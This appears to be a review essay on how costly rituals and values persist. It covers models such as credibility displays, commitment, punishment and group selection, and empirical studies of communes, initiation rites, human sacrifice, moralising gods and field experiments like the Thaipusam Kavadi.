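Starting from 60 percent, the share of performers rises to 62 percent in the next generation and eventually settles at about 94 percent. Starting from 50 percent, it falls to 47.5 percent and then continues to zero. The tipping point is about 56 percent. If the expense forces out more than one performer in nine, the ritual dies out from any starting point. So a society can keep a ritual that makes every performer poorer if the expense is low enough, but a new ritual needs something else to get it past the tipping point.

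In the signalling model, the villagers reward the performer with their trust. In Henrich's model, the churchgoer's neighbours follow his example rather than favour him, and he may never benefit. Brusse and his co-authors add that signalling models take the number of committed people as given and explain how others identify them, while Henrich's model takes as given that people trust those who act on their words and explains how many come to believe. A single fast or pilgrimage can work in both ways, but only signalling gives a reason to expect performers to be more cooperative than other people. Field researchers have tried to test that prediction.

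Henrich's mechanism preserves the sacrifice, because an act that required none would convince nobody. It also preserves the content of the belief, because the belief must justify the practice. A background check couldn't replace donating to a church, because it wouldn't show whether the donor believes in heaven. A perfect lie detector might make the sacrifice unnecessary as evidence, but the belief could still spread, and believers would still think they had a reason to give.

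The beliefs that spread in Henrich's examples are usually instrumental, though. Someone who gives in order to be rewarded in heaven thinks he is making a good investment. The mechanism preserves a non-instrumental value only if it spreads the conviction that something is worth doing for its own sake, as when pupils come to love music because their teacher gives up her evenings to it. It also depends on learners trusting sincere people, which the model takes as given. This trust is usually useful, because people who eat a mushroom, for example, have generally taken some care to make sure it is safe. But if learners who copied only the rich did much better, competition could erode the trust, and the costly practices that depend on it would disappear too.

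### Values as commitments

A person who blushes when she lies is at a disadvantage whenever she wants to lie, but others can safely do business with her. The economist Robert Frank analyzed this tradeoff in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) and developed the analysis in a book, *Passions within Reason* (1988). Many profitable arrangements require people to commit to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes, and someone who truly cares about keeping her word, or about avenging an insult, is already committed to such actions.

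Suppose two people have $10 to divide. The proposer can offer an even split, or keep $8 and offer the responder $2. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts $2, but a proud one would rather have nothing than be treated like that. If proposers can see which kind of responder they face, they offer the proud one $5 and the other $2. The proud responder never has to refuse, and she earns $3 more in every bargain because she is willing to give up the $2.

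If proposers can't tell proud responders from plain ones, the outcome depends on how common pride is. Let *r* be the share of responders who are proud. A proposer who offers 2 makes 8(1 − *r*) on average, and one who offers 5 makes 5, so he offers 2 as long as *r* is below 3/8. Below 3/8, proud responders therefore get nothing while plain ones get 2, and pride dies out. Above 3/8, proposers offer everyone 5, so proud and plain responders do equally well. The proud share can then drift, and if it falls below 3/8 it collapses. Pride can have an advantage even when recognition is imperfect. If proposers spot a rare proud responder with probability *p* and otherwise offer her 2, which she rejects, she makes 5*p* on average, which beats the plain responder's 2 once *p* exceeds 40 percent. Pride must also be hard to fake. If plain responders can fake it convincingly, they get the same offers, and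 proposers soon learn to disregard displays of pride.

This way of reasoning goes back to the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who called it the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. People act on their preferences, their actions produce material payoffs, and the payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Later work mostly confirmed that when preferences are hidden and members of a large population meet at random, evolution favours people who behave as though they cared only about material success. However, *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* proves that a taste for punishing unfair offers can succeed even among anonymous players if they interact in small groups. A hidden value can also persist without being recognised if its holders deal with one another often enough. In one example game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get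 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A few cooperators among many defectors do better than the defectors if more than a third of the cooperators' encounters are with each other.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how preferences evolve when any preference over outcomes can arise. If players can see each other's preferences, the only outcomes that last are efficient ones, in which the players do as well together as the game allows. Suppose everyone in the game above chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, and so averages 2.25. A few newcomers arrive who recognise each other. They cooperate among themselves, earning 3 each, and choose at random with everyone else. They do better than the others and take over. A pointless ritual would disappear in the same way, since newcomers could drop it among themselves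 and do better.

That result depends on the established population treating newcomers the same as everyone else. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, let players' preferences depend on whom they are dealing with, and found almost the opposite. Suppose the established players still choose at random among themselves but always defect against newcomers. If newcomers make up 1 percent of the population, they earn at most 1 in nearly all their encounters and average about 1.02. The established players average at least 2.24, so the newcomers die out. The established population is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it returns to its former state after a small invasion by a rival type.

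The same holds for any symmetric outcome that gives players more than the 1 they could guarantee themselves in this game against an opponent trying to hurt them. If the players could also burn half a unit of wealth each round, a population that cooperated and burned it would keep 2.5 each and be just as secure, provided its members recognised one another and punished everyone else. But newcomers who arrived together and made up 40 percent of the population would do better than the established players who chose at random. A population that survives one small invasion may also fail if rivals keep arriving, a harder test known as stochastic stability.

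Commitment, unlike signalling, protects sincerely held values. A responder who merely calculated that a proud reputation was useful would accept 2 if a proposer offered it, and once proposers knew that, they would always offer it. But commitment protects only values that change how others treat their holder. Pride, honesty and loyalty clearly do. It is harder to see why anyone would offer better terms to a lover of unsold music, unless composers favour other composers. Even among moral values, some may be able to stand in for others. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico treat care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as changes to the payoffs in simple two-person games. They find that all five are evolutionarily stable, but that a smaller set is enough to describe every stable preference.

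A person can also be bound without a conscience, by signing an enforceable contract or leaving a deposit with a third party. Herold and Kuzmics point out that another group of theorists had already obtained a very similar result for players who choose commitment devices instead of having preferences. Honesty loses its commercial advantage where such a device is cheap and reliable, but keeps it where nobody can write an enforceable contract, for example because no court could tell whether someone had broken it.

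### Punishment can uphold almost anything

Suppose each member of a group of 100 people gives up 1 unit of payoff to perform a ritual, and will give up another 0.02 to take 0.1 away from anyone who skips it. If one person skips the ritual, they keep 1 unit but lose 9.9 to punishment by the other 99, a net loss of 8.9. The calculation is the same whether the ritual is useful, like washing hands, or wasteful, like burning part of the harvest.

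But punishing also lowers a member's payoff. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish provide a public good that others can enjoy without contributing. A member who performs the ritual but never punishes saves 0.02 each time somebody skips. If such members spread until fewer than ten punishers are left, a member who skips gains more than he loses in punishment, and the ritual collapses. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a solution in which people also punish those who fail to punish. A member who doesn't punish then loses 9.9 to save 0.02. Norm enforcement of this kind can sustain any behaviour that lowers a person's payoff by less than the punishment for abandoning it. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, styles of dress and harmful customs such as female genital cutting as possible examples, and *Peer punishment promotes enforcement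 of bad social norms* adds norms of sexual purity.

Here punishment protects the content of the norm from easier substitutes. A villager who replaced a five-hour ceremony with a five-minute one would be breaking the norm, even if the short version did the same job equally well. But punishment protects only conduct, so a member who secretly despises the ceremony but performs it correctly does as well as one who loves it. Without enforcement, both would be better off stopping.

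*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a recent model in which whether a norm evolves depends on how much following it reduces an individual's payoff, not on how it affects the group. Harmful norms are therefore as likely to arise as useful ones.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* doubts the step from punishing shirkers to punishing everyone who fails to punish, and questions whether real people punish non-punishers. It points out that Boyd and Richerson found a stable state with a good deal of cooperation before they added that rule. On this view, people punish largely because it gets more work out of others. That would narrow the range of norms punishment can sustain, because a punisher gains when a shirker starts working but usually gains nothing when a neighbour follows a norm such as burning incense.

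### Competition between groups

If punishment can uphold many different norms, groups will have different norms, and some groups will do better than others. In cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast, absorb or are imitated by other groups. Richerson et al. (2003) follow the geneticist George Price in counting any selection on heritable differences between groups as group selection.

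A simple example has two groups of 100 people, with 80 carriers of a costly norm in the first and 20 in the second. Carriers help their whole group to grow. In each round, the number of non-carriers is multiplied by 1 plus half the carrier share of their group, which is initially 1.4 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. Because the norm is costly to carriers, their number is multiplied by only 95 percent of that factor.

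| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Carrier share before | Carrier share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 106.4 | 28.0 | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Second group | 20.9 | 88.0 | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Both together | 127.3 | 116.0 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

The share of carriers falls within both groups but rises overall. In Price's decomposition, the first group's faster growth adds 3.1 percentage points to the overall share, and the declines within the groups subtract 0.8.

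Critics of group selection have long objected that such gains don't last. If the two groups keep growing under the same rules, carriers reach about 64 percent of the total after eleven rounds. By then most people belong to the first group, so its faster growth can add little more to the carriers' overall share, while their share within the group keeps falling. Carriers are back below half of the total by the twenty-seventh round, and their share eventually falls to nothing. Migration makes matters worse because it mixes the groups and reduces the differences that selection between them depends on.

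Defenders reply that culture can stop carriers from losing ground within their group, which genes seldom can. According to the review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, following a norm is in a person's own interest if others punish those who break it. Carriers then lose nothing to their neighbours, and newcomers who learn the local norm don't dilute it. Suppose enforcement brings the first group to 100 percent carriers and the second to none. Even with the cost of the norm, the first group grows by 42.5 percent a round, while the second doesn't grow. After five rounds carriers make up 85 percent of the total, and their share is still rising. The norm can also spread without the weaker group dying out, because its members may copy the more successful group or move there.

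The reply works if enforcement is reliable and puts little burden on the enforcers, but critics of Boyd and Richerson's second rule doubt that it is and does. The reply also covers only norms that benefit the group. In the example, carriers made their group grow. A group that enforces a burdensome ritual with no such benefit will fall behind groups that don't, so the original argument against costly values applies again, with groups in place of individuals. A less burdensome norm that benefits the group as much will also win, even though any single member who tried to introduce it would have been punished. But there are usually far fewer groups than individuals, so luck matters more. Among ten groups of equal standing, the rule of thumb for drift suggests that selection starts to outweigh luck only when a norm puts its group at a disadvantage of about 5 percent.

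## Historical and cross-cultural comparisons of costly ritual

If costly rituals keep free-riders out and hold groups together, groups that demand more of their members should last longer. The communes of nineteenth-century America are a good test because each had a fixed location, a list of members and usually a known beginning and end. Each also had to get its members to work for the common good, even though shirkers would eat as well as everyone else.

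Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used historical data to count the requirements that 83 of these communes imposed on members, such as fasts, food taboos and limits on possessions, sex and contact with outsiders. They then compared the count with how long each commune survived. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, even after adjustment for population, income and founding date, but the number of requirements made no detectable difference among secular communes.

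The secular result is hard to explain with a simple signalling theory. Giving up tobacco is as hard for a socialist as for a Baptist, so it should deter free-riders in both secular and religious communes. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested that religion might matter because members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a few bad harvests give them less reason to leave. But a reward in heaven is an instrumental reason to stay, so the communes' survival is weak evidence about non-instrumental values.

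The main problem with the study is that some communes could have longer lists of rules because they lasted longer. A commune that lasts eighty years has more time to add requirements than one that fails after two, and more visitors to record them.

### Modern communes

Older studies often compared the survival of religious and secular communes without adjusting for other differences between them. In one sample of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, against 17 percent of the secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, tested the link between religion and survival in modern groups, using directories of American communes from 1995 and 2000. Of the 454 communes they could trace, 85 had disbanded. Religious communes again did better, but by much less, with 86 percent surviving the five years compared with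 78 percent of the others.

Bader and his co-authors then adjusted for size, age, land ownership and several other features at once, using the 233 communes with complete data. The last column of the table gives the adjusted odds ratio, which is the odds of survival for communes with a feature divided by the odds for otherwise similar communes without it.

| Feature | Survived, with it | Survived, without it | Adjusted odds ratio |
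|---|---|---|---|
| Commune owns its land | 90.1% | 81.8% | 2.5 |
| Rural location | 85.8% | 81.4% | 2.1 |
| Fee to join | 88.2% | 82.6% | 2.0 |
| Religious path | 86.0% | 77.6% | 1.5 |
| Shared income | 83.1% | 84.0% | 0.45 |

Of these, only land ownership had a statistically significant effect. Doubling a commune's membership also raised its odds of survival by nearly 40 percent, and each extra year of age raised them by about 8 percent. Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no direct effect on survival and that almost all earlier researchers were wrong.

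That is too strong, because the odds of survival were still about 1.5 times as high for religious communes as for the rest after adjustment, down from about 1.8 times before it. The adjusted estimate is smaller and comes from a sample half the size, so chance could explain it. The same goes for joining fees and rural isolation, which the researchers included because such costs might deter free-riders. Adjusting for age is also questionable, because a commune is old only if it has survived. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and if religion helped them through their early years, the adjustment would hide some of that help.

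The 96 communes that the researchers dropped because they couldn't trace them could matter even more, since many had probably folded. If all 96 had folded and about 58 were religious, religious and secular communes would have failed at the same rate. The directories also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Christian group that has held property in common, with interruptions, since the sixteenth century. A study of whether demanding religious communities last would ideally include both.

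### Survivors and causes

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a practice only by the cases that lasted long enough for someone to count them. Suppose a hundred demanding communes and a hundred easygoing ones start in the same year. Half of the demanding ones collapse after a year, before anyone writes about them, and the other half last thirty years. The easygoing ones all last twenty. A historian working from the surviving documents would conclude that demanding communes lasted ten years longer than easygoing ones. But the hundred demanding communes lasted fifteen and a half years on average, four and a half years less than the easygoing ones.

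It is easy to make the same mistake about rituals in general. We see a pilgrimage that people still make and think of some benefit that explains it, but the rituals that ruined the people who performed them are no longer there to observe, and few descendants remain to describe them.

Even a complete list of groups wouldn't show that they survived because their rituals were costly. A prosperous group can afford more festivals. A founder with unusual authority may impose strict rules and also settle the quarrels that would otherwise break up the group. Strict rules may also attract people who were already devoted and would have kept the group together without them. The rules then help only by selecting devoted members, and a less demanding test might do that equally well.

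The best evidence would come from groups whose rules changed for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, but such cases are rare. For example, if a law banned fasting in a randomly chosen half of a country's communes and those communes then broke up sooner, differences in founders or finances would be an unlikely explanation.

### How quickly defeat can spread a custom

Cultural group selection requires groups to disappear fast enough to have an effect. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis and Robert Boyd, with the ecologist Peter Richerson, estimated how often this happened in New Guinea, where ethnographers had recorded wars between small neighbouring groups. Peter Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, about 18 percent of clans went extinct per 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from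 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7 percent.

Extinction here seldom meant that everyone died. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) explains that most members of a defeated clan fled to other groups, which took them in. The clan's customs could still disappear if the refugees adopted those of their hosts.

Richerson and colleagues (2016) write in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* that, at these rates, a custom that helped groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. To see roughly why it takes so long, suppose that 16.7 percent of the clans without a custom disappear each generation, that clans with it never do, and that surviving clans of both kinds are equally likely to fill the empty places. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by 20 percent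 each generation. The custom takes 24 generations, or about 600 years, to spread from a tenth of all clans to nine tenths. If it only halves the risk of extinction, it takes about 1,150 years.

The pace in New Guinea is slow compared with the losses a costly norm can suffer inside a group. If holders of a norm lose 1 percent a year to neighbours who ignore it, their odds fall by 22 percent in a generation. That slightly more than cancels the 20 percent gain from a custom that makes clans invulnerable. At this pace, such a norm still needs enforcement within each group.

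The calculation also assumes that the custom determined who won. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea reports contain little information about which customs spread through victory, and a clan could lose simply because it was small or had few allies. They regard the Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, as a more informative case. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the Nuer's success to their customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. These customs helped to maintain larger tribes, which could field larger forces, and the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This case offers at least a plausible explanation of how a custom could lead to victory, but it is only one case, and it was chosen because the Nuer won.

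Victors also spread customs that had nothing to do with their victory. If an army wins because it has better horses, its prayers and burial rites may spread too. These are correlated traits, so selection for one also makes the other more common. A costly ritual can spread this way for centuries even while it makes the people who practice it slightly weaker.

Turchin adds that the speed of selection depends on the size of the competing groups. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so although clans disappeared often, whole language groups seldom did. He attributes the small scale of wars there to mountains and forest. On the open Eurasian steppe, a few language groups repeatedly replaced their rivals across thousands of kilometres. If every clan that speaks a language shares a ritual, one clan's victory over another does not spread that ritual.

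Norms can also spread without war when groups copy their neighbours. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson model this imitation and find that useful norms can spread quickly under plausible conditions. Actual institutions may be harder to copy. In a 2016 review, Richerson and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see all of another society's rules working together, and that nobody can try out an institution alone, because it works only once enough people follow it.

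### War and painful rites

Many societies made boys into men by cutting their skin, knocking out their teeth or removing their foreskins, while others had a mild ceremony or none. In *Scars for war*, Sosis, Kress and Boster (2007) used a large archive of ethnographic reports to compare explanations for the difference. Painful rites might show a young man's commitment to the men who would depend on him, or advertise his quality to possible wives.

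Across 60 societies, the frequency of warfare was the best predictor of how costly a society's rites were. Permanent marks such as scars were more common where men fought outsiders than where they fought other communities of their own people. In those internal wars, an enemy might later become an ally, so a man might not want a permanent mark of his allegiance.

These 60 societies are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. If ten societies descend from one ancestral society that scarred its boys and fought its neighbours, all ten may have inherited both practices, so they may provide only one case of a link between scarring and warfare. The data on warfare are also weak, because colonial governments had often suppressed local wars before ethnographers arrived.

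Kundtová Klocová and colleagues cite the warfare finding as support for signalling theory but contrast it with work by Gabriel Šaffa and colleagues. In a 2022 study of genital cutting around the world, Šaffa, Jan Zrzavý and Pavel Duda dealt with Galton's problem by placing societies on a family tree and estimating where the practice had begun. They inferred that male genital cutting probably arose in societies where men had several wives who lived apart, which suggests that it had more to do with competition over mates and paternity than with preparation for war. The study covers only genital cutting, so scarring and knocking out teeth could still have a different explanation.

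Neither study measured whether societies with painful rites survived longer or won more wars. Even a perfect correlation between war and scars would not show that the scars helped, because war might instead give older men more power over younger ones and a reason to use it.

### Rites that served rulers

Human sacrifice is probably the clearest example of a ritual that harmed people who had no say in it. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Joseph Watts and colleagues studied 93 traditional Austronesian societies, a group of related peoples spread from Madagascar to Easter Island. Forty practised human sacrifice: 5 of the 20 egalitarian societies, 17 of the 46 with moderate inherited differences in rank, and 18 of the 27 with rigid ones. Chiefs and priests typically ordered the killings, and the victims were often slaves or others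 of low status.

The researchers used a family tree of the Austronesian languages to estimate the order in which these features appeared and disappeared. Their models suggested that sacrifice made societies with inherited rank less likely to lose it and more likely to develop rigid classes. It did not seem to create inherited rank where there had been none. Watts and his co-authors conclude that sacrifice helped elites keep control by terrifying everyone else and giving their authority a divine basis.

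The tree deals with Galton's problem better than a simple count does, but nobody observed the ancestral societies, so their customs can only be estimated. The models also included only sacrifice and rank, and population growth or conquest could have encouraged both.

If the conclusion is right, sacrifice persisted without being a costly value for those who decided to continue it. A chief who killed a slave lost a worker and gained obedience, while the slave suffered nearly all the harm. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the whole society became stronger. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues more generally that people, where they can, judge and reshape their group's norms in their own interest rather than simply absorbing them. When groups are in conflict, this often produces norms that help the whole group, because members share its fate. But a chief who is safe from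 outside enemies has less reason to care whether a ritual helps anyone else.

### Moralising gods and missing data

Some scholars think that belief in moralising gods, which punish people for wronging one another, allowed large societies to form by making strangers trustworthy. On this view, the resources spent on worship were worthwhile because they made larger societies possible. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, published in *Nature* in 2019 by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, tested the idea using data on 414 societies from 30 regions over ten thousand years. The data came from Seshat, a database in which researchers record features of past societies. The paper reported that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex, too late to have caused the growth.

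Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that Seshat contained no information either way for about 60 percent of the entries on moralising gods. Whitehouse and his colleagues had treated these blanks as evidence that the gods were absent. When Beheim's team dropped that assumption, the order reversed and moralising gods came first, although the team warned that the data had other serious problems. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the *Nature* paper in 2021.

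The gaps in the data were systematic, because most evidence about what people believed comes from writing, which tends to appear in societies that are already large. Suppose a people begins to fear a moralising god in year 100, becomes a large kingdom in year 300 and starts to write in year 500. A researcher who assumes the belief was absent before year 500 will conclude that it arose two centuries after the kingdom, when it actually arose two centuries before. Adding more societies of the same kind would make the researcher more confident in this conclusion without correcting it.

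The retraction didn't settle whether moralising religion or complex societies came first. Seshat's researchers revised their data and measures, and in 2022 Turchin and colleagues published a new analysis, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*. They again found that moralising religion had not driven the growth of complex societies, and argued that warfare, supported by agricultural and other resources, had encouraged both. The data had improved, but any account of what people believed before they could write still involves a good deal of inference.

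Missing information could distort the commune studies in a similar way. If a commune failed within a year and its papers don't mention fasting, a historian might record that its members didn't fast. Short-lived communes would then seem to have had fewer rules, and rules would seem to prolong a commune's life.

### Practices that lapsed or became cheaper

Hawaii's system of *kapu*, or sacred prohibitions, forbade men and women to eat together and barred women from eating pork and most kinds of banana. Breaking a *kapu* could mean death. In 1819, a few months after the death of his father, King Kamehameha II ate with the women of his court and ordered the destruction of the temples. A cousin who fought for the old religion died in battle before the end of the year. Some Hawaiians continued to worship in private, but the public system, which had lasted for centuries, collapsed in months. Its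 survival had evidently depended heavily on the support of the powerful.

Practices that demand a lot of effort can also give way to easier ones. Medieval Genoese merchants relied on personal reputation to keep their trading partners honest. As the merchants grew richer and had more to manage, keeping track of reputations took more time than they could spare. They eventually adopted formal legal rules based on Roman law, according to work by the economic historian Avner Greif that the 2016 review describes. Like the background check in the imaginary village, the law served the same purpose with less effort.

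A religious authority can also make a ritual less demanding. Catholics had abstained from meat on Fridays for centuries, but in 1966 Pope Paul VI allowed national bishops to substitute other forms of penance. The American bishops lifted the strict obligation for most Fridays that November. The bishops of England and Wales also relaxed it but restored it in 2011, so a demanding practice can return if people in the institution remember it and someone has the authority to ask for it.

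Some changes may have had no competitive cause. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports comparative studies in which customs tied to the physical environment changed more slowly than those tied to social life. This may be because a bad fishing method soon leaves people hungry, while many different social customs work about equally well. Such customs can appear and disappear by drift.

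The Amana Colonies in Iowa gave up one costly practice, communal living, but kept another, their church services. German Pietists had settled there in the 1850s, holding property in common and eating in communal kitchens. By the early 1930s the colonies were in financial trouble, and many young members wanted more freedom. In 1932 the members voted to turn the common property into a company, separate from the church, with themselves as shareholders. The kitchens closed and people began to work for wages.

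## Field studies and experiments on ritual and norm enforcement

Records of old communes and clans seldom show what each person gave up for a ritual or got in return. Researchers who work with living communities can ask about both and run experiments.

Many researchers have studied the Thaipusam Kavadi, a Hindu ritual that Tamils in Mauritius perform each January or February. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues describe ten days of fasting and prayer, followed by hours of walking in procession with a *kavadi*, a portable altar that often weighs more than 50 kilograms. Participants pierce their skin with hooks, spikes or rods, and some pull the altar by the hooks. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals* reports that most people spend 3,000 to 5,000 rupees preparing a kavadi, but an elaborate one can cost 40,000. *Effects of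 extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* found no harm to participants' physiological health, and those who took part more intensely reported greater improvements in how they felt.

### Why free-riders stay away

Anyone willing to endure the hooks could join the procession and then exploit the trust it earned. The anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that people who grow up with a ritual find it less burdensome than outsiders do, so demands that members accept will deter others. Kundtová Klocová and her co-authors tested this against their own theory, that believers, unlike free-riders, count supernatural benefits. They published both theories' predictions before collecting their data.

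The researchers then interviewed 169 Tamils and 200 Christians in streets, parks and shopping centres. Half, chosen at random, looked at a photograph of someone taking part in the Kavadi and imagined doing the same. The rest imagined hiking with a heavy backpack, which let the researchers separate opinions about the ritual from opinions about hard exercise.

| Opinion of the Kavadi | Tamils | Christians |
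|---|---|---|
| Preparing for it costs more than 4,000 rupees | 76% | 54% |
| It would hurt only a little or not at all | 77% | 41% |
| Would it help with money troubles? (most common answer) | Certainly | Quite likely |
| Most prominent benefit | Closeness to God | Stronger faith |

Tamils also expected the ritual to take less effort and listed more benefits. The two groups gave similar estimates of the preparation time. When they imagined the hike, they hardly differed on its financial cost or its benefits.

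Sosis's theory fits the answers about pain but not those about money. The researchers conclude that differences in perceived benefits do more to keep free-riders out than differences in perceived costs. The two groups didn't differ reliably on how much trust the ritual would earn.

The low ratings for pain may reflect good manners, because Tamils take visible suffering during the Kavadi as a sign of insincerity or unworthiness. The researchers' theory that devotees accept hardship to obtain supernatural benefits also failed a test. If it were correct, devotees should expect more hardship to bring more benefits, but the most common answer in both groups was that it would not. The researchers suggest that the photographs already showed about as much hardship as their mostly middle- and upper-class participants thought proper.

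A more serious problem is that Christians are not the free-riders the theory describes. They might look suspicious in a Hindu procession, which gives them another reason to stay away. A better test would involve Tamils who doubt that the god Murugan grants favours but want their neighbours' trust.

Many of the benefits Tamils named are also instrumental. Someone who carries an altar to cure an illness would probably stop if he lost faith in the cure. Closeness to God is more like something people want for its own sake.

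### Generosity after the ordeal

If the Kavadi identifies cooperative people, those who go through it should be more generous than others. In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues compared people at the Kavadi with people at a collective prayer. Each received 200 rupees, about two days' pay for an unskilled worker, for completing a survey and could then donate some of it anonymously. Dimitris Xygalatas says in UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* that the Kavadi performers gave more than twice as much as the prayer group. Those who reported more pain also gave more.

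But the friends and relatives who had only watched the Kavadi also gave generously. Signalling doesn't explain this, because watching involves little sacrifice and so is weak evidence of commitment. Credibility-enhancing displays explain it better, because they work by persuading the audience. *The Effects of Extreme Rituals on Moral Behavior*, a separate field experiment that measured honesty with die rolls, found that extreme rituals improved the behaviour of observers but not of performers.

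Generous people may also be more likely to choose the ordeal. Some laboratory evidence suggests that suffering can itself increase giving. *The Martyrdom Effect* (Olivola and Shafir, 2011) reports five experiments in which people contributed more to a cause when they expected contributing to be painful and difficult. But these people suffered in order to help the cause, whereas the Kavadi performers had finished suffering before anyone asked them for money.

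Israeli kibbutzim are communities that traditionally share their income equally. In religious kibbutzim, men and women share a faith and a way of life, but men have a heavier ritual burden because Orthodox Judaism gives them most duties of communal prayer. In *Does It Pay To Pray?*, Ruffle and Sosis (2003) had pairs of anonymous members of the same kibbutz draw money from a common fund. Each player chose between taking more for themselves and leaving more to grow for both. Men who attended synagogue every day took the least. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women, so shared belief alone doesn't explain the daily attenders' restraint.

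Daily prayer may make men cooperative, or cooperative men may be more willing to pray daily. The later published version, *Does It Pay To Pray? Costly Ritual and Cooperation*, allows for both. The second explanation is enough for attendance to work as a signal, because attendance is informative if cooperative men choose it more often than others do.

Rituals may also encourage cooperation more by bringing people together than by requiring sacrifice. *Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people* found more cooperative attitudes among Kenyans who had taken part in traditional mourning rituals. Interviews suggested that the rituals improved communication and encouraged people to do things together, so a gathering that required less sacrifice might have the same effect.

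### Burning money to find partners

*Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (Lang, Chvaja and colleagues, 2022) studied signalling without religion in 372 Czech students. An initial game sorted them into cooperators, selfish players, and "tempted" players, who cooperated unless they could earn enough by cheating. They would later play five rounds of another game in groups of four. In each round, each player would receive 40 crowns and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally.

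Before these rounds, each student chose between an ordinary group and one whose members destroyed some of their money every round to show commitment. The researchers randomly set this amount at either 6 crowns (15 percent) or 1 crown (2.5 percent).

| Type of player | Chose the group that burned 6 crowns | Chose the group that burned 1 crown |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted | 46% | 70% |
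| Selfish | 32% | 61% |

The higher price seemed to separate the types better, although the difference between the two prices could be due to chance. The higher price also drove away more than four in ten cooperators. Players contributed nothing 6 percent of the time in the groups that burned 6 crowns, compared with 25 percent in the ordinary groups under the same condition.

Even so, members who burned 6 crowns earned no more than those who burned nothing, and members who burned 1 crown earned the most. Because the pot doubles, a group's average earnings equal what each member has left after burning, multiplied by one plus the share they contribute. If a group that burns nothing contributes half its money, its members average 60 crowns a round. To match that, members who each burn 6 crowns must contribute 76 percent of the rest, while members who each burn 1 crown must contribute only 54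 percent.

The experiment shows that a costly signal can help cooperators find each other even when, presumably, nobody values the sacrifice for its own sake. It also includes a cheaper signal that pays better. Lang and his co-authors suggest that a single expensive initiation might work better than the repeated payments in their experiment, and that high-cost signals might be worthwhile in war or dangerous hunts, where one free-rider can ruin the whole effort.

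### Help from neighbours

Outside the laboratory, a ritual's rewards may come as help with childcare, farm work or money. The anthropologist Eleanor Power asked people in two South Indian villages whom they relied on for support. Villagers were more likely to name neighbours who worshipped regularly and performed public religious acts, and these neighbours were also more likely to provide help. However, *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks* (Ge, DongZhi and Mace, 2024) cites Power's finding that villagers were less likely to form relationships with people who made grand displays at the annual festival.

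Ge and her co-authors found a similar pattern among 289 residents of a Tibetan farming village. Some had made pilgrimages lasting months, prostrating themselves every few steps. Each person received a pilgrimage score based on how often they had travelled and how demanding the journeys were. With an increase of one standard deviation in that score, the odds that a given neighbour would turn to the person for help rose by 14 percent. Regular daily practice, such as reciting prayers at home, raised the odds by 17 percent, though it made no reliable difference to requests for loans or emotional support.

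The Tibetan survey recorded whom people would turn to for help, so a pilgrim named by many villagers may simply have had more work to do. But villagers tended to name people who also named them, which suggests that helpers could expect something in return. Wealthier families also made more or longer pilgrimages, and people who were already well connected may have found it easier to go.

*Religious parents receive more alloparental aid in rural Bangladesh* (Samore, Sosis and colleagues, 2025) more directly measured the help that parents received, using data on 455 children of 305 Muslim and Hindu couples and on 1,115 people of the same faith who helped care for them. If ritual is a signal, it should influence only people who can see it. Fathers who practised more in public received more frequent help from carers in general, while mothers who practised more at home received more frequent help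 only from carers who lived with them. An increase of one standard deviation in these practices raised the odds of more frequent help by 22 percent for the fathers and 30 percent for the mothers.

The results only partly fit the theory. Mothers' public practice made no detectable difference, nor did fathers' private practice, even to carers in the same house. Mothers who practised more at home had fewer carers. Because the researchers surveyed each family only once, they couldn't rule out that parents with more help had more time to pray.

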